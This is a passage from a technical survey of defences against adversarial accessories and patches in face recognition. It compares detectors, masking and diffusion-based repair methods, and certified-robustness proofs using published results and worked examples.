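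Deb and colleagues also did not test an adaptive attacker. The attacks targeted ArcFace and took no account of the detector or the purifier. One of their side experiments suggests that this matters. During training, a separate network checks whether the generator's images look real, and the generator learns to fool that network but not the detector. When the detector did both jobs, so that the generator also learned to fool it, the detector's accuracy fell to exactly 50%. This happened during training, not in an attack on a finished detector, but a real attacker would also be trying to fool the detector.

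### Attacks missing from the training data

A detector trained on one attack may be useless against another. In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (2023), Wang, Xian and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images. It detected 99.9% of PGD images but only 49.2% of images from TIM, an attack designed to transfer between models. It detected none from Adv-Makeup, which paints a local pattern resembling make-up.

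A detector can miss even a weaker version of the attack it was trained on. One trained on FGSM changes of 15 brightness levels caught every image at that strength, 81.2% at 10 levels and none at 5.

Their own detector, like FaceGuard's, is trained without ready-made attacks. It learns from real photographs and copies that the researchers altered with random noise or small patches of blended colour around the eyes, nose and mouth. The detector divides the image into 49 regions and bases its decision on the most suspicious one, so a small pattern is not averaged away.

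The researchers scored the detector by AUC, the probability that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random real one. The AUC was at least 99.7% for eight noise attacks on LFW, and 96.6% for Adv-Makeup on CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-resolution celebrity photographs. The Adv-Makeup result is encouraging for local patterns, but the make-up was added digitally, not worn on a real face. After training on LFW, the detector failed to detect attacks on CelebA-HQ, so an operator would probably have to retrain it for each type of camera or collection.

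### A detector that stopped only honest users

AmI ("Attacks meet Interpretability"), a 2018 detector for face recognition, assumes that a sound decision depends on features people can understand, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), AmI finds the neurons that respond to these features, strengthens them and weakens the rest. If the adjusted network and the original network identify different people, AmI rejects the image.

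Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found dodging attacks that reduced AmI's detection rate to 0%. AmI still rejected 9.9% of non-adversarial images, so a system using it would have been better off without it. Carlini built the attacks against the recognition network alone, repeating the process until one misled both that network and AmI's.

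*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) partly defends the method, showing that it is very sensitive to its settings but that other settings still work against Carlini's attack. This does not show how well those settings would work against an attacker who prepared for them. FaceGuard's 99.8% is likewise best read as its accuracy against attackers who do not know about it.

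### Which detectors have faced worn accessories?

Peng, Qin and colleagues (2024) built a detector specifically for this threat, described in *Detection of Adversarial Facial Accessory Presentation Attacks Using Local Face Differential*. It compares each region of the face with the same region in a reference photograph, then combines the differences into one decision. They tested it on their own database, which covers different attacks, accessories, lighting and cameras. They report that it worked under conditions absent from its training and outperformed existing liveness checks and adversarial detectors.

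A reference photograph is available whenever someone claims an identity, as at a passport gate, but not when a camera scans a crowd. The method must also handle people who enrolled without glasses and now wear them, since their faces differ from the reference around the eyes too. The paper's abstract reports no error rates, including for these people.

Two other designs try to distinguish adversarial patterns from ordinary objects by their effect on the model's output. Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe SentiNet as finding the region that most influences the decision, pasting it onto clean images and checking whether it changes their classification too. Ordinary glasses should rarely do that, while a pattern designed to work on many faces should do it often. A pattern made for one wearer's face might not, so it could escape detection. TaintRadar relies on the model's output varying more when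 key regions are changed in an attacked image than in a clean one. Both designs use a classifier's labels, so an open-set system would need an adapted version. Other detectors mark individual suspicious pixels instead of judging the whole image.

The newest detectors combine liveness checks with the detection of digital forgeries, but their test data leave out adversarial accessories, so high scores on these data don't show whether a detector can catch patterned glasses or stickers. Liu, Yuan and colleagues assembled UniAttackData+, which has 697,347 videos and 54 types of attack. The 14 physical types are prints, screen replays, paper cut-outs and three kinds of 3D mask, and all 16 adversarial types are digital. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) uses part of this collection. *UniShield* (2026) builds on an earlier version with two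 physical and 12 digital types.

False alarms on ordinary glasses, scarves and medical masks are just as poorly documented. LFW includes people in glasses and hats, but neither Deb and colleagues nor Wang, Xian and colleagues report a separate error rate for these people. An operator would need that figure most, because a detector can have a low average error rate across all honest users and still repeatedly stop the same people who wear glasses.

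### Ninety-nine true alarms and 10,000 false ones

Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 honest attempts and 100 attacks, and its detector catches 99% of the attacks but also flags 1% of the honest attempts. The detector raises 99 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If a guard needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, the false ones take about 83 hours.

This problem doesn't show up in the balanced tests in the literature, because half of their images are attacks. At FaceGuard's false alarm rate on LFW, the same million honest attempts would produce about 3,100 false alarms, still about 30 for every attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about one in 10,000. LFW is too small to demonstrate a rate that low, because even a detector that made no mistakes on its 9,164 real photographs could have a true false alarm rate as high as one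 in 3,000.

Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on the consequences of each one. NIST's recommended limit of 5% on false non-matches already allows up to 50,000 failures per million genuine attempts. A detector that adds 10,000 more might be tolerable on a phone that then asks for a passcode. It would be much harder to justify alongside one of the best current algorithms, which can reject fewer than 2,000 genuine attempts per million.

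### Is it enough to know that something is wrong?

Even a perfect detector cannot identify the person in an image it flags. Advocates of robust recognition therefore prefer a model that still identifies Anna in her patterned frames, which would also spare honest users a separate check.

For access control, the gap may not matter much. Someone trying to pass as Anna at a bank or a passport gate needs the system to accept them, so a refusal defeats the attack. The system can then prompt the person to take off their glasses or refer them to staff. The same applies to some dodging attacks. A person applying for a second passport under another name wants to avoid a match with their first passport photo, but the passport office can demand a new photograph.

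Surveillance is different because the attacker wants the system to fail. If a station camera discards a suspicious image, the person on the watchlist still goes unrecognised, as they would without the detector. An alarm helps only if someone is close enough to stop that person, and with 100 false alarms for every real one, staff would mostly stop innocent people. The operator needs to identify the person, using either a model that tolerates the pattern or a repaired image. FaceGuard tries to repair images, but its 77% success rate is for digital changes spread over visible skin. A purifier can subtract faint noise to reveal the face beneath, but it can't recover what opaque frames or a mask cover, because the image doesn't contain it.

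## Can the suspicious region be found and masked or redrawn?

Instead of trying to clean the pixels that an accessory covers, as FaceGuard's purifier would, some defences discard them. They find the patterned region, cover it or paint something new over it, and then recognise the person from the rest of the face. The recognition model receives

(1 − M̂)·x + M̂·r

where x is the photograph, M̂ marks the pixels that the defence believes the accessory covers, and r is the replacement. In masking, r is a plain colour. In redrawing, an image generator supplies it.

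Masking works only if the defence locates the pattern accurately and the model can recognise a face with a piece missing. *RADAP*, which proposes a masking defence, tests the second condition separately. The researchers trained MobileFaceNet, a small network designed for phones, to recognise 100 people. They attacked it with patterned accessories, then covered each accessory using its true outline, so errors in location could not affect the result. The network identified only 64.2% of faces with the glasses covered and 62.0% with a face mask covered. A version trained on partly hidden faces identified 91.4% and 87.5%.

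### Training on irregular gaps

Hiding random parts of the training photographs is an established way to make a network tolerate gaps. The usual version, Cutout, hides rectangles, but glasses and masks have more complicated outlines. RADAP generates irregular shapes instead:

1. Draw a random strength for each of the wave patterns, from broad to fine, that together can make up an image.
2. Divide each strength by the wave's frequency raised to a power δ, so that broad waves dominate.
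3. Add the waves together with an inverse Fourier transform, which produces a smooth grey picture rather like clouds.
4. Turn the brightest fraction λ of the pixels into the mask.

Each draw gives different blobs, sometimes several separate ones. When training the recognition model, RADAP picks λ at random between 0 and 1, so the mask may hide almost nothing or almost everything. In tests that again used the true outlines, rectangular gaps reached 88.7% for glasses and 83.1% for face masks, and irregular gaps gave better results.

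Clean accuracy also rose, from 89.4% with ordinary training to 93.0% with rectangles and 94.1% with irregular gaps. Adversarial training usually lowers it. Hiding parts of photographs also makes them harder to memorise, which may explain some of the gain on this small training set. A model trained on millions of faces might gain less.

### Finding the pattern

RADAP locates the accessory with a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to capture the whole scene and then expands it to label every pixel. The U-Net is trained on photographs with irregular adversarial patches covering 2% to 30% of the image. RADAP generates these patches with PGD, varying the number of steps from 1 to 1,000 so that the training data includes both half-finished and fully optimised patterns.

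Mistakes at the border of a patch are easy to make and leave strips of the pattern visible. The training loss therefore gives border pixels extra weight:

L = −(1/N) Σ e^(β·g) · [ M·log M̂ + (1 − M)·log(1 − M̂) ]

M is 1 for pixels in the patch and 0 for the others, M̂ is the segmenter's estimated probability that a pixel is in the patch, N is the number of pixels, and g measures how sharply M changes at each pixel. Away from the patch's border, g is 0 and the weight is 1. On a straight vertical or horizontal border, g is 4, so with β = 1 the weight is about 55.

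When the segmenter had trained only on rectangular patches, this weighting raised accuracy against irregular ones from 65.9% to 77.6%. When it had trained on irregular patches, the weighting added only 0.1 points (78.8% to 78.9%), so most of the improvement came from the variety of training shapes.

The segmenter is itself a neural network, and an attacker who knows it can design a pattern that it overlooks. RADAP counters this with a step called split and fill. It divides the 112 × 112 image into 64 cells of 14 × 14 pixels and counts the pixels that the segmenter has flagged in each. If the count is above 14, it covers the whole cell, and otherwise it leaves the cell alone. Since each cell has 196 pixels, the attacker has to hide nearly all of the pattern in a cell from the segmenter to keep that cell visible.

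### How RADAP compares

The closest rival in the tests is Segment and Complete (SAC), a 2022 defence for object detectors. It also uses a U-Net to mark adversarial pixels, then extends the marked area into a fuller patch shape in case the U-Net missed part of the patch. PatchZero similarly classifies individual pixels and relies on adversarial training, according to *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025), a paper on attacks that such defences miss. RADAP's comparison does not include PatchZero.

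The table shows how many faces the 100-person MobileFaceNet identified under dodging attacks. Local gradients smoothing blurs areas with unusually sharp detail, and PatchCleanser is a masking method with provable guarantees. In the last two columns, the attacker also knows the defence.

| Defence | Clean | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask | Glasses, adaptive | Face mask, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
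| DOA | 80.1% | 3.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 87.6% | 47.3% | 60.8% | 13.4% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 92.7% | 5.2% | 63.2% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| SAC | 93.0% | 30.8% | 90.7% | 79.2% | 14.4% | 69.8% |
| RADAP without split and fill | 94.0% | 91.4% | 92.6% | 87.5% | 16.5% | 4.6% |
| RADAP | 94.0% | 84.7% | 91.3% | 83.6% | 82.9% | 81.8% |

Against an attacker who ignores the defence, the segmenter alone works as well as the true outline. Adding split and fill in this case lowers accuracy on glasses by almost seven points, because its square cells cover more of the face than the frames do. But without split and fill, an attacker who knows the segmenter cuts accuracy on glasses to 16.5%.

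SAC handled compact shapes well but glasses badly. On face masks, part of RADAP's lead came from better occlusion training. With RADAP's recognition model, SAC identified 83.5% of masked faces, almost exactly the same share as the complete RADAP.

DOA's 3.2% is far below the roughly 85% it reached against glasses on ten people. RADAP's test used ten times as many people, a rival team's implementation of DOA and a different network, and the choice of network can greatly affect DOA's results. RADAP held up better when the network changed. Its segmenter was trained only on attacks against MobileFaceNet, yet accuracy against glasses was between 86.1% and 89.5% on three other networks. Switching to three attack methods that were not in its training data, two of them designed to transfer between models, also made almost no difference.

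### Is the adaptive test strong enough?

A yes-or-no mask gives an attacker no useful gradient, so the researchers replaced the segmenter's cut-off with a smooth curve to calculate the attack. Split and fill adds another cut-off, the count of 14 pixels, and the paper describes no smooth substitute for it. That cut-off may have left the attack without a useful gradient, which would make 82.9% too optimistic.

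An attacker might also exploit the rule by making the segmenter flag 15 pixels in each of the 64 cells. That is less than 8% of the image, but it would cover the entire face, which would be a successful dodge. But a pattern confined to the glasses may not be able to affect the segmenter's output across the whole image. The test covered only dodging, on one closed-set network.

All the attacks in the paper could change a pixel by at most 30% of the brightness range (about 76 levels out of 255), a cap that real frames don't have, and nobody wore a printed pattern in these tests. A bolder pattern would mislead the recognition model more but might also be easier to find, so it is hard to tell whether the cap helped the attacks or the defence.

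### Open-set results

The open-set recognition tests used the same segmenter with five embedding models on LFW, at a false match rate of one in 1,000. With the complete RADAP, the models matched 98.0% to 99.5% of same-person pairs when there was no attack, 97.1% to 99.5% with adversarial stickers, 73.1% to 97.7% with glasses, and 66.6% to 93.2% with face masks. With SAC, they matched at most 6.5% on glasses.

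The results vary mostly with the recognition model. All the low figures came from the three small MobileFaceNets, while the two larger networks matched at least 96% of pairs with glasses and 90% with masks. When the gap in the face was largest, a phone-sized model rejected about a third of genuine users. RADAP's best result, 97.7% of pairs matched with glasses, is only slightly above the 97.1% that simple gradient smoothing achieved on the same network, so the attack was probably weak there.

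### How a diffusion model exposes a patch

RADAP's segmenter must be trained on adversarial patches. A diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures, can find them with little or no such training. DiffPure, the cleaning method that helped against DiffPrivate, uses a diffusion model to remove faint adversarial noise, but it fails on patches. The patch survives if DiffPure adds only a little noise to the picture, and adding enough to remove the patch also destroys the picture's content.

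Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFender*, noticed something useful between these extremes. At a medium noise level the model restores the ordinary parts of the picture well but struggles with the patch, and two attempts at restoring it come out differently. The disagreement reveals where the patch is. DIFFender works as follows:

1. Add noise to the photograph at half the maximum level.
2. Restore it twice in a single quick step, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with no prompt.
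3. Subtract one result from the other, repeat three times and average the differences.
4. Mark the areas of large difference, smooth them and widen them slightly so that no edge of the patch remains.
5. Redraw the marked area with the full diffusion process and a prompt such as "clean".

DIFFender can learn its prompts as vectors instead of using real words, and it needs just eight attacked images to do so. The training rewards an accurate mask and a redrawn picture that resembles the original in both pixels and internal features.

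*DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a change of resolution instead of prompts to find the patch. It shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height, then reconstructs the full-size version with a diffusion model. The patch loses its fine adversarial detail in the process, so it changes more than its surroundings. The same model then redraws the patch from the pixels around it.

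To estimate the patch's size, DiffPAD counts the pixels that changed by more than a threshold τ, which rises with the average error of the reconstruction:

τ = 0.066 × (mean squared error) + 14.90

It then slides a square window of that area across the image and picks the position with the most changed pixels. Fu and colleagues justify the formula by proving that the reconstruction error has an upper limit proportional to the patch's area. An upper limit does not guarantee that larger patches cause larger errors, so they also tested this on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and found that the relationship was roughly linear.

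The square window is a serious drawback for faces. Frames that cover 6.5% of a 224 × 224 image have the same area as a square 57 pixels wide, but a square that size would hide perhaps one lens and leave the rest of the pattern in place. Fu and colleagues name adversarial eyeglasses as a case that doesn't fit their assumption.

### Results on faces

Kang and colleagues tested DIFFender on LFW with FaceNet, using two attacks. GDPA optimises both the pattern and the position of a patch. RHDE takes a fixed, natural-looking picture, such as a cartoon sticker, and searches for the most damaging place to put it. Jedi, a defence they compared with DIFFender, looks for areas with unusually high entropy and fills them in. The table gives recognition accuracy.

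| Defence | RHDE | GDPA | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| JPEG compression | 17.8% | 16.8% | 44.1% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 53.5% | 71.9% | 60.9% |
| Jedi | 43.9% | 74.2% | 100.0% |
| SAC | 43.2% | 77.3% | 100.0% |
| DIFFender | 60.7% | 81.1% | 100.0% |

DIFFender did best against both attacks, without any tuning on faces. It was only slightly better than SAC against GDPA, but much better against the natural stickers, where SAC and Jedi barely helped. Even with DIFFender, two in five faces with a sticker went unrecognised.

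The clean column is weak evidence about honest users, because the team tested only images that the undefended model already gets right. The JPEG compression result also looks implausibly bad. Yang and colleagues found that compression caused only six extra errors in 6,000 LFW pairs, whereas here more than half of the clean faces fail. Kang and colleagues attribute this to changes across the whole image, which disrupt the local features that face recognition depends on, but a much harsher compression setting could also be responsible. Neither attack was designed to get around the defence, so the table does not measure how well DIFFender would protect face recognition against an adaptive attacker.

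There is hardly any evidence that DiffPAD works on faces. Fu and colleagues show one example attacked with GDPA, which a network identified correctly and with high confidence after DiffPAD redrew it. They don't report accuracy over a set of faces.

### Results on general images, and running time

Most of the evidence for both methods comes from ImageNet, with patches covering about 5% of the picture. Under two attacks that used approximate gradients through the defence, DIFFender kept 88.3% and 71.9% accuracy, and DiffPAD kept 90.0% and 88.3%. For DiffPAD, the gradients were calculated as if the defence left the image unchanged, so the attacker could not use them to work out how to hide a patch from it. An attack that accounted for the defence's changes to the image could lower accuracy further.

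DIFFender's accuracy fell to 70.5% when the patch covered 10% of the image and 56.6% at 15%. A cloth mask covers about 25%. In a physical test with stickers on ten kinds of everyday object, DIFFender raised accuracy from 28.9% to 80.9% when the camera faced the object directly. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024) later extended DIFFender to infrared cameras, but for detecting pedestrians, not recognising faces.

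Fu and colleagues timed several methods on 256 × 256 images, using data-centre graphics processors. SAC took 0.27 seconds per image, Jedi 0.32, DiffPAD 2.45 and DiffPure 8.59. A passport gate could perhaps tolerate DiffPAD's delay, but a phone would have far less computing power. DIFFender saves time by redrawing an image only if it finds a patch, so most honest users would wait only for the quick search.

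### Whose eyes does the generator draw?

On ImageNet, redrawing the masked region worked better than leaving it blank. With one network, DIFFender's accuracy on clean images was 91.4% with redrawing and 86.3% without, and redrawing added four to six points under attack. But redrawn fur only has to look like dog fur for the network to recognize a dog. A face recognition system needs the wearer's own features, and if frames hide the area around the eyes, the generator has to invent much of it.

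*Generative Face Completion* (2017) reports that recognition was much less accurate on completed faces than on the originals, especially when the missing area was large. In *Does Generative Face Completion Help Face Recognition?* (2019), Mathai, Masi and AbdAlmageed rendered glasses, hats, hands and microphones onto LFW photographs and had a network fill in the covered areas. Completion recovered some of the lost accuracy when the object hid little of the face, but helped less with large objects at the edge of the picture. The test was easier than a real attack because the objects were ordinary and the network received their exact outlines.

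Better generators produce more convincing faces, but those faces may not match the real person's. In *Overcoming False Illusions in Real-World Face Restoration with Multi-Modal Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), faces restored without an identity guide kept their high visual quality but took on false identity information. *HDRFace* (2026), also about restoring poor photographs, lists eye corners and tooth alignment among the details its model can still invent. According to *Diffusion for De-Occlusion* (2026), a paper on recognising people by their ears, most biometric systems use features that tolerate gaps in preference to reconstruction, partly because generic redrawing can distort identity cues.

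The usual remedy is to give the generator information about whose face it is drawing. *Face Inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a generator guided by an embedding from a face recognition model. *When Diffusion Models Forget Who You Are* (2026) reports that methods that use reference photographs preserve identity much better than generic methods.

That works for photo editing, where the person's identity is known, but it is risky for verification. Suppose Ben claims to be Anna while wearing a pattern that raises his similarity score to 0.40. If the system covers the pattern, his score should drop back towards 0.05 and he fails. If it redraws the area using Anna's stored photograph, it may paint Anna's eyes onto Ben's face and help him pass. Guiding the redrawing with the embedding from Ben's own image is no safer, because his pattern has already moved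 it towards Anna's.

Unlike redrawing, masking adds no false evidence about the eyes, but it leaves less true evidence for telling people apart. The model might even rate two strangers as more similar once both have the same grey shape across their faces. For access control, where a wrong refusal does little harm, masking still seems the safer choice. Redrawing is more appealing for a watchlist, but any false resemblance it creates could lead police to the wrong person.

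No study of these defences appears to have measured how often photographs of two different people match after repair. RADAP's open-set test comes closest by fixing the false match rate at one in 1,000, but the paper does not report whether the threshold was set on masked or untouched faces. If the test used LFW's standard 3,000 pairs of different people, that rate corresponds to only three pairs. DIFFender's face test reports only accuracy. A proper test would set the threshold on ordinary photographs, repair many pairs of different people and count the new matches. It could also redraw each face several times, because a score that changes with every attempt must depend heavily on invented detail.

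### Patterns that do not look suspicious

All these methods assume that an adversarial pattern looks unusual, at least to a network. Dutta and Zhang designed the IAP attack to break that assumption. It places a patch where the model is sensitive and the picture has enough texture to hide changes. It then alters the brightness of the existing pixels while keeping their basic colour, and penalises changes that people would notice. In a study, 28 participants picked out the attacked picture 4.2% of the time.

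The table shows how often patches made a network label ImageNet pictures as a toaster after each defence had processed them. The first row shows results for a conventional, conspicuous patch.

| Attack | SAC | Jedi | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional patch | 2.7% | 46.8% | 35.5% | 33.2% |
| IAP | 100% | 78.6% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

Dutta and Zhang built the patches against the recognition network alone, so the attacker did not need to know which defence was in place. On faces, IAP succeeded in 94.5% to 99.4% of attempts against four undefended closed-set networks, but Dutta and Zhang did not test the locators on faces. They also did not include RADAP in the comparison. Its segmenter was trained on patches with much larger changes, so it might well miss IAP patches too.

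Wearing such a pattern would be harder than adding it to a digital image. IAP's patches cover 14% of the image and have to blend with the pixels beneath them, so a printed version on the face would need to match the wearer's skin and stay aligned with it, though printed IAP patches succeeded about 70% of the time on everyday objects. An attacker wearing glasses or a cloth mask has an easier task, because the accessory itself attracts no suspicion and only its pattern has to look ordinary.

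*Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (2026) describes earlier work that used a diffusion model to make natural-looking patches that fooled face recognition. Such patches could be particularly hard for DIFFender and DiffPAD to find, because both rely on a diffusion model having trouble reproducing the patch.

Newer locators relax some of the older assumptions, but they are for general image classifiers rather than face recognition. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) does not require the defender to know a patch's size or position. *CertMask* (2025) needs the patch's size but proves that masking will work wherever the patch is and whatever it looks like, even if it is as inconspicuous as IAP's.

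## Can a face recognition model be proved robust?

The robustness figures so far come from tests, which cover only the attacks that somebody ran. A certificate is a proof that no change to the image within a stated limit can alter the model's decision, so it also covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet. Researchers have proved robustness for open-set face recognition when the change has a small L2 norm, but patterned glasses exceed such limits many times over. Other proofs cover attacks that completely repaint part of the image. These suit accessories much better, but they were developed for image classification and would have to be adapted for a system that compares embeddings.

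### A proof from the triangle inequality

A network f is 1-Lipschitz if its embeddings never move further than its input does:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ for all images x and x′

Both distances are L2, and pixel values here run from 0 to 1. A developer can build such a network by constraining every layer never to increase distances, because a chain of such layers cannot increase them either.

Suppose the system declares a match when two embeddings are less than τ apart. Anna's photograph x gives an embedding at distance τ − m from her stored embedding e, so she is inside the threshold by a margin m. If an attacker adds a change δ, the triangle inequality gives

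‖f(x + δ) − e‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − e‖ + ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ (τ − m) + ‖δ‖

Any change whose L2 norm ‖δ‖ is below m keeps the new distance below τ, so the match holds. With a threshold of 1.1 and a distance of 0.8, m is 0.3. The same argument applies to impersonation, so if Ben's embedding is 1.4 away from Anna's, no change smaller than 0.3 can bring him within the threshold.

The margin m is called the certified radius. A radius of 0.3 is small. Spread evenly over the 37,632 colour values of a 112 × 112 crop, it allows each value to change by about 0.4 brightness levels out of 255.

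*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, contrasts this approach with verification, in which a separate algorithm examines a finished network. Exact verification is very hard for deep networks, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network gives a radius with each decision. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model gets right with at least a chosen radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, since an image without a certificate may still resist every attack.

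A classifier's margin is the gap between its highest class score and the next one (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). Open-set face recognition has no class scores and compares angles instead of raw distances, so robustness proofs for classifiers do not apply to it directly.

### What happens when every embedding has length 1?

Scaling the network's raw output vector to length 1 can magnify a small movement of that vector. If the raw vector has length 0.1, moving it by 0.05 can turn it by 30°. If it has length 10, the same movement turns it by less than 0.3°.

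In general, moving a vector of length R by a distance r turns it by at most arcsin(r/R). If a face is at an angle θ from the stored embedding and the threshold is at an angle T, the decision cannot change while

r < R · sin |T − θ|

provided the two angles are less than 90° apart. Anna was 52° from her stored embedding, with the threshold at about 70°. The sine of the 18° difference is 0.31, so her certified radius is 0.31 if her raw vector has length 1, and 3.1 if it has length 10.

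Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) published the first certificate for open-set face recognition in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*. Their main theorem is that a 1-Lipschitz model is certifiably robust under angular distance. The same condition applies to classifiers, but face recognition needed a new proof. They also found that the certified radius is proportional to the length of the raw vector, and derived an upper limit on the radius a model can achieve.

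When Paik and colleagues used a standard training method for face recognition, the certified radii were very small. This is probably because losses such as ArcFace depend only on angles, so a network that produces vectors of length 0.1 does as well in training as one that produces vectors of length 10. The developer cannot multiply the outputs by 100 afterwards, because that would also multiply the distances between them and break the 1-Lipschitz condition. Paik and colleagues proposed a different training method that gives much larger radii.

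Their released model is a custom 22-layer network trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, which Paik co-wrote, reports its accuracy on LFW. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, it matched 84.0% of genuine pairs, while three ordinary models matched about 99.7% at similar or lower false match rates. At its most accurate threshold, it matched 94.8% of genuine pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of pairs showing different people. That is about 250 errors in 6,000 pairs, compared with 18 for RobFR's undefended ArcFace model and 522 for its PGD-trained one. The three models differ in size and training data, so the proof requirement may not explain the whole difference.

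A developer might recover some accuracy by training the robust model to imitate a more accurate one. *LipSim* (2023) trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the embeddings of an unconstrained model that predicts how similar two pictures look to people, then fine-tuned the network on human judgements. For face recognition, the network could learn from a strong face model instead.

### Averaging embeddings over noise

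Randomised smoothing avoids the need for a special network. For classifiers, *Position* (2025) gives the certified radius as

r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The model classifies a noisy copy as the leading class with probability at least p₁ and as the runner-up with probability at most p₂. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, the radius is 0.32.

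Because an open-set system has no class probabilities, Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, average the embeddings themselves:

g(x) = average of f(x + ε) over random noise ε with standard deviation σ

They proved that if every embedding has length 1, a change to the image moves g by at most √(2/(πσ²)), or about 0.80/σ, times the size of the change. The scaling step that complicates Paik and colleagues' proof helps here because it limits how much any single noisy copy can change the average.

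Pautov and colleagues studied few-shot learning, which resembles searching a gallery. The model meets classes that were not in its training data and represents each by a prototype, the average embedding of a few examples. It assigns a new image to the nearest prototype. If c₁ is the nearest and c₂ the next, the distance from g to the boundary between them is

γ = ( ‖c₂ − g‖² − ‖c₁ − g‖² ) / ( 2‖c₂ − c₁‖ )

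Dividing γ by 0.80/σ gives the certified radius. (The paper prints the denominator's norm squared, which overstates the distance when the two prototypes are less than 1 apart.)

For verification, the margin to the threshold can replace γ. Anna's similarity of 0.62 corresponds to a distance of 0.87 between embeddings, and the threshold of 0.35 corresponds to a distance of 1.14, so the margin is 0.27. With σ = 0.25, her certified radius is about 0.08, assuming the noise does not move her embedding further from the stored one.

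The system cannot compute the average exactly, so it estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies. Random scatter makes the estimated distances too large on average. Pautov and colleagues correct for this by making two independent estimates of g, subtracting the prototype from each and taking the dot product of the results. Its expected value is the true squared distance, for which they compute a confidence interval.

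Certifying one image of a bird took 0.04 seconds when starting with 1,000 noisy copies and 4.7 seconds when starting with 100,000. These timings are for a small four-layer network on a data-centre graphics processor, so a full-size face model would take longer. The datasets contained birds and everyday objects but no faces. The closest biometric parallel is *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (2024), which derives a certified radius for recognising voices. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) instead bounds the cosine similarity between the smoothed embedding and the original clean one, which is closer to how face systems make decisions.

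*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that smoothing's certificates hold only with high probability, so up to about one in 1,000 may be wrong, and that each certificate needs thousands or tens of thousands of passes through the network. It instead scales Lipschitz networks, whose certificates are certain, to a billion parameters. Smoothing does scale to larger models and datasets than exact verification, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026).

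### How large a change do glasses make?

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Eyeglass frames that cover 6.5% of it change about 9,784 of them. If each changes by 0.5, half the brightness range, the L2 size of the change is

0.5 × √9,784 ≈ 49.5

In a 112 × 112 crop, the same frames would produce a change of about 24.7.

Published radii are far smaller than the frames' L2 change of 49.5. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) reports certified results at radii of up to 72/255, or 0.28, which is about 175 times smaller. Part of the gap comes from image size, because the same visible change has a larger L2 size in an image with more pixels. On the 32 × 32 images common in this research, proportionally sized frames would make a change of about 7.1, which is still 25 times the paper's largest radius.

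Smoothing the embeddings cannot guarantee robustness to glasses either. Two embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so even an unattainable margin of 2 gives a radius of only 2.5σ. A radius of 49.5 would require noise with a standard deviation about 20 times the full brightness range, which would erase the face. Wu and colleagues' poor results with smoothing against glasses are consistent with this.

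Better training cannot fully close this gap. Suppose a system compares photographs of Anna and Ben with Anna's stored photograph. It certifies that hers still matches after any change of L2 size up to r₁, and that his still fails to match after any change up to r₂. The sum r₁ + r₂ cannot exceed the distance between the two photographs, because some blend of them would then have to both match and not match. If the photographs typically differ by 50 brightness levels per value, they are about 76 apart at 224 × 224 pixels, so the two radii cannot both exceed 38. An L2 limit large enough for glasses therefore also allows changes that turn Anna halfway into Ben. A useful limit has to account for glasses leaving most of the face unchanged.

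### Limiting the area instead of the size

A patch certificate covers attacks that use any colours inside a region of limited size, usually a square placed anywhere in the image. Chiang and colleagues published the first defence with such a certificate, but training it on large images took too much computation.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) replaces the random noise of ordinary smoothing with a fixed set of partial views. Its most effective version shows the classifier one vertical strip of the image at a time and hides the rest. The strip moves through every horizontal position, wrapping around at the edge, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction.

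A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + s − 1 strips of width s. At worst, the attacker switches all of those strips' votes from the winner to the runner-up, so the result is safe if the winner leads by more than 2(m + s − 1) votes. For example, if the face image is 112 pixels wide and the strips are 10 pixels wide, a patch 24 pixels wide touches 33 of the 112 strips. If Anna has 90 votes and Ben has 20, the attacker can narrow the result to 57 against 53, but Anna still wins. The method examines every strip, so its certificates are certain, unlike those of ordinary smoothing.

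Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of small colour photographs of objects against 5 × 5 patches, nearly twice as many as Chiang and colleagues, and raised clean accuracy from 47.8% to 83.8%. Against 42 × 42 patches on ImageNet, certified accuracy was only 13.9% and clean accuracy was 44.6%. A narrow strip often shows too little of an object to identify it.

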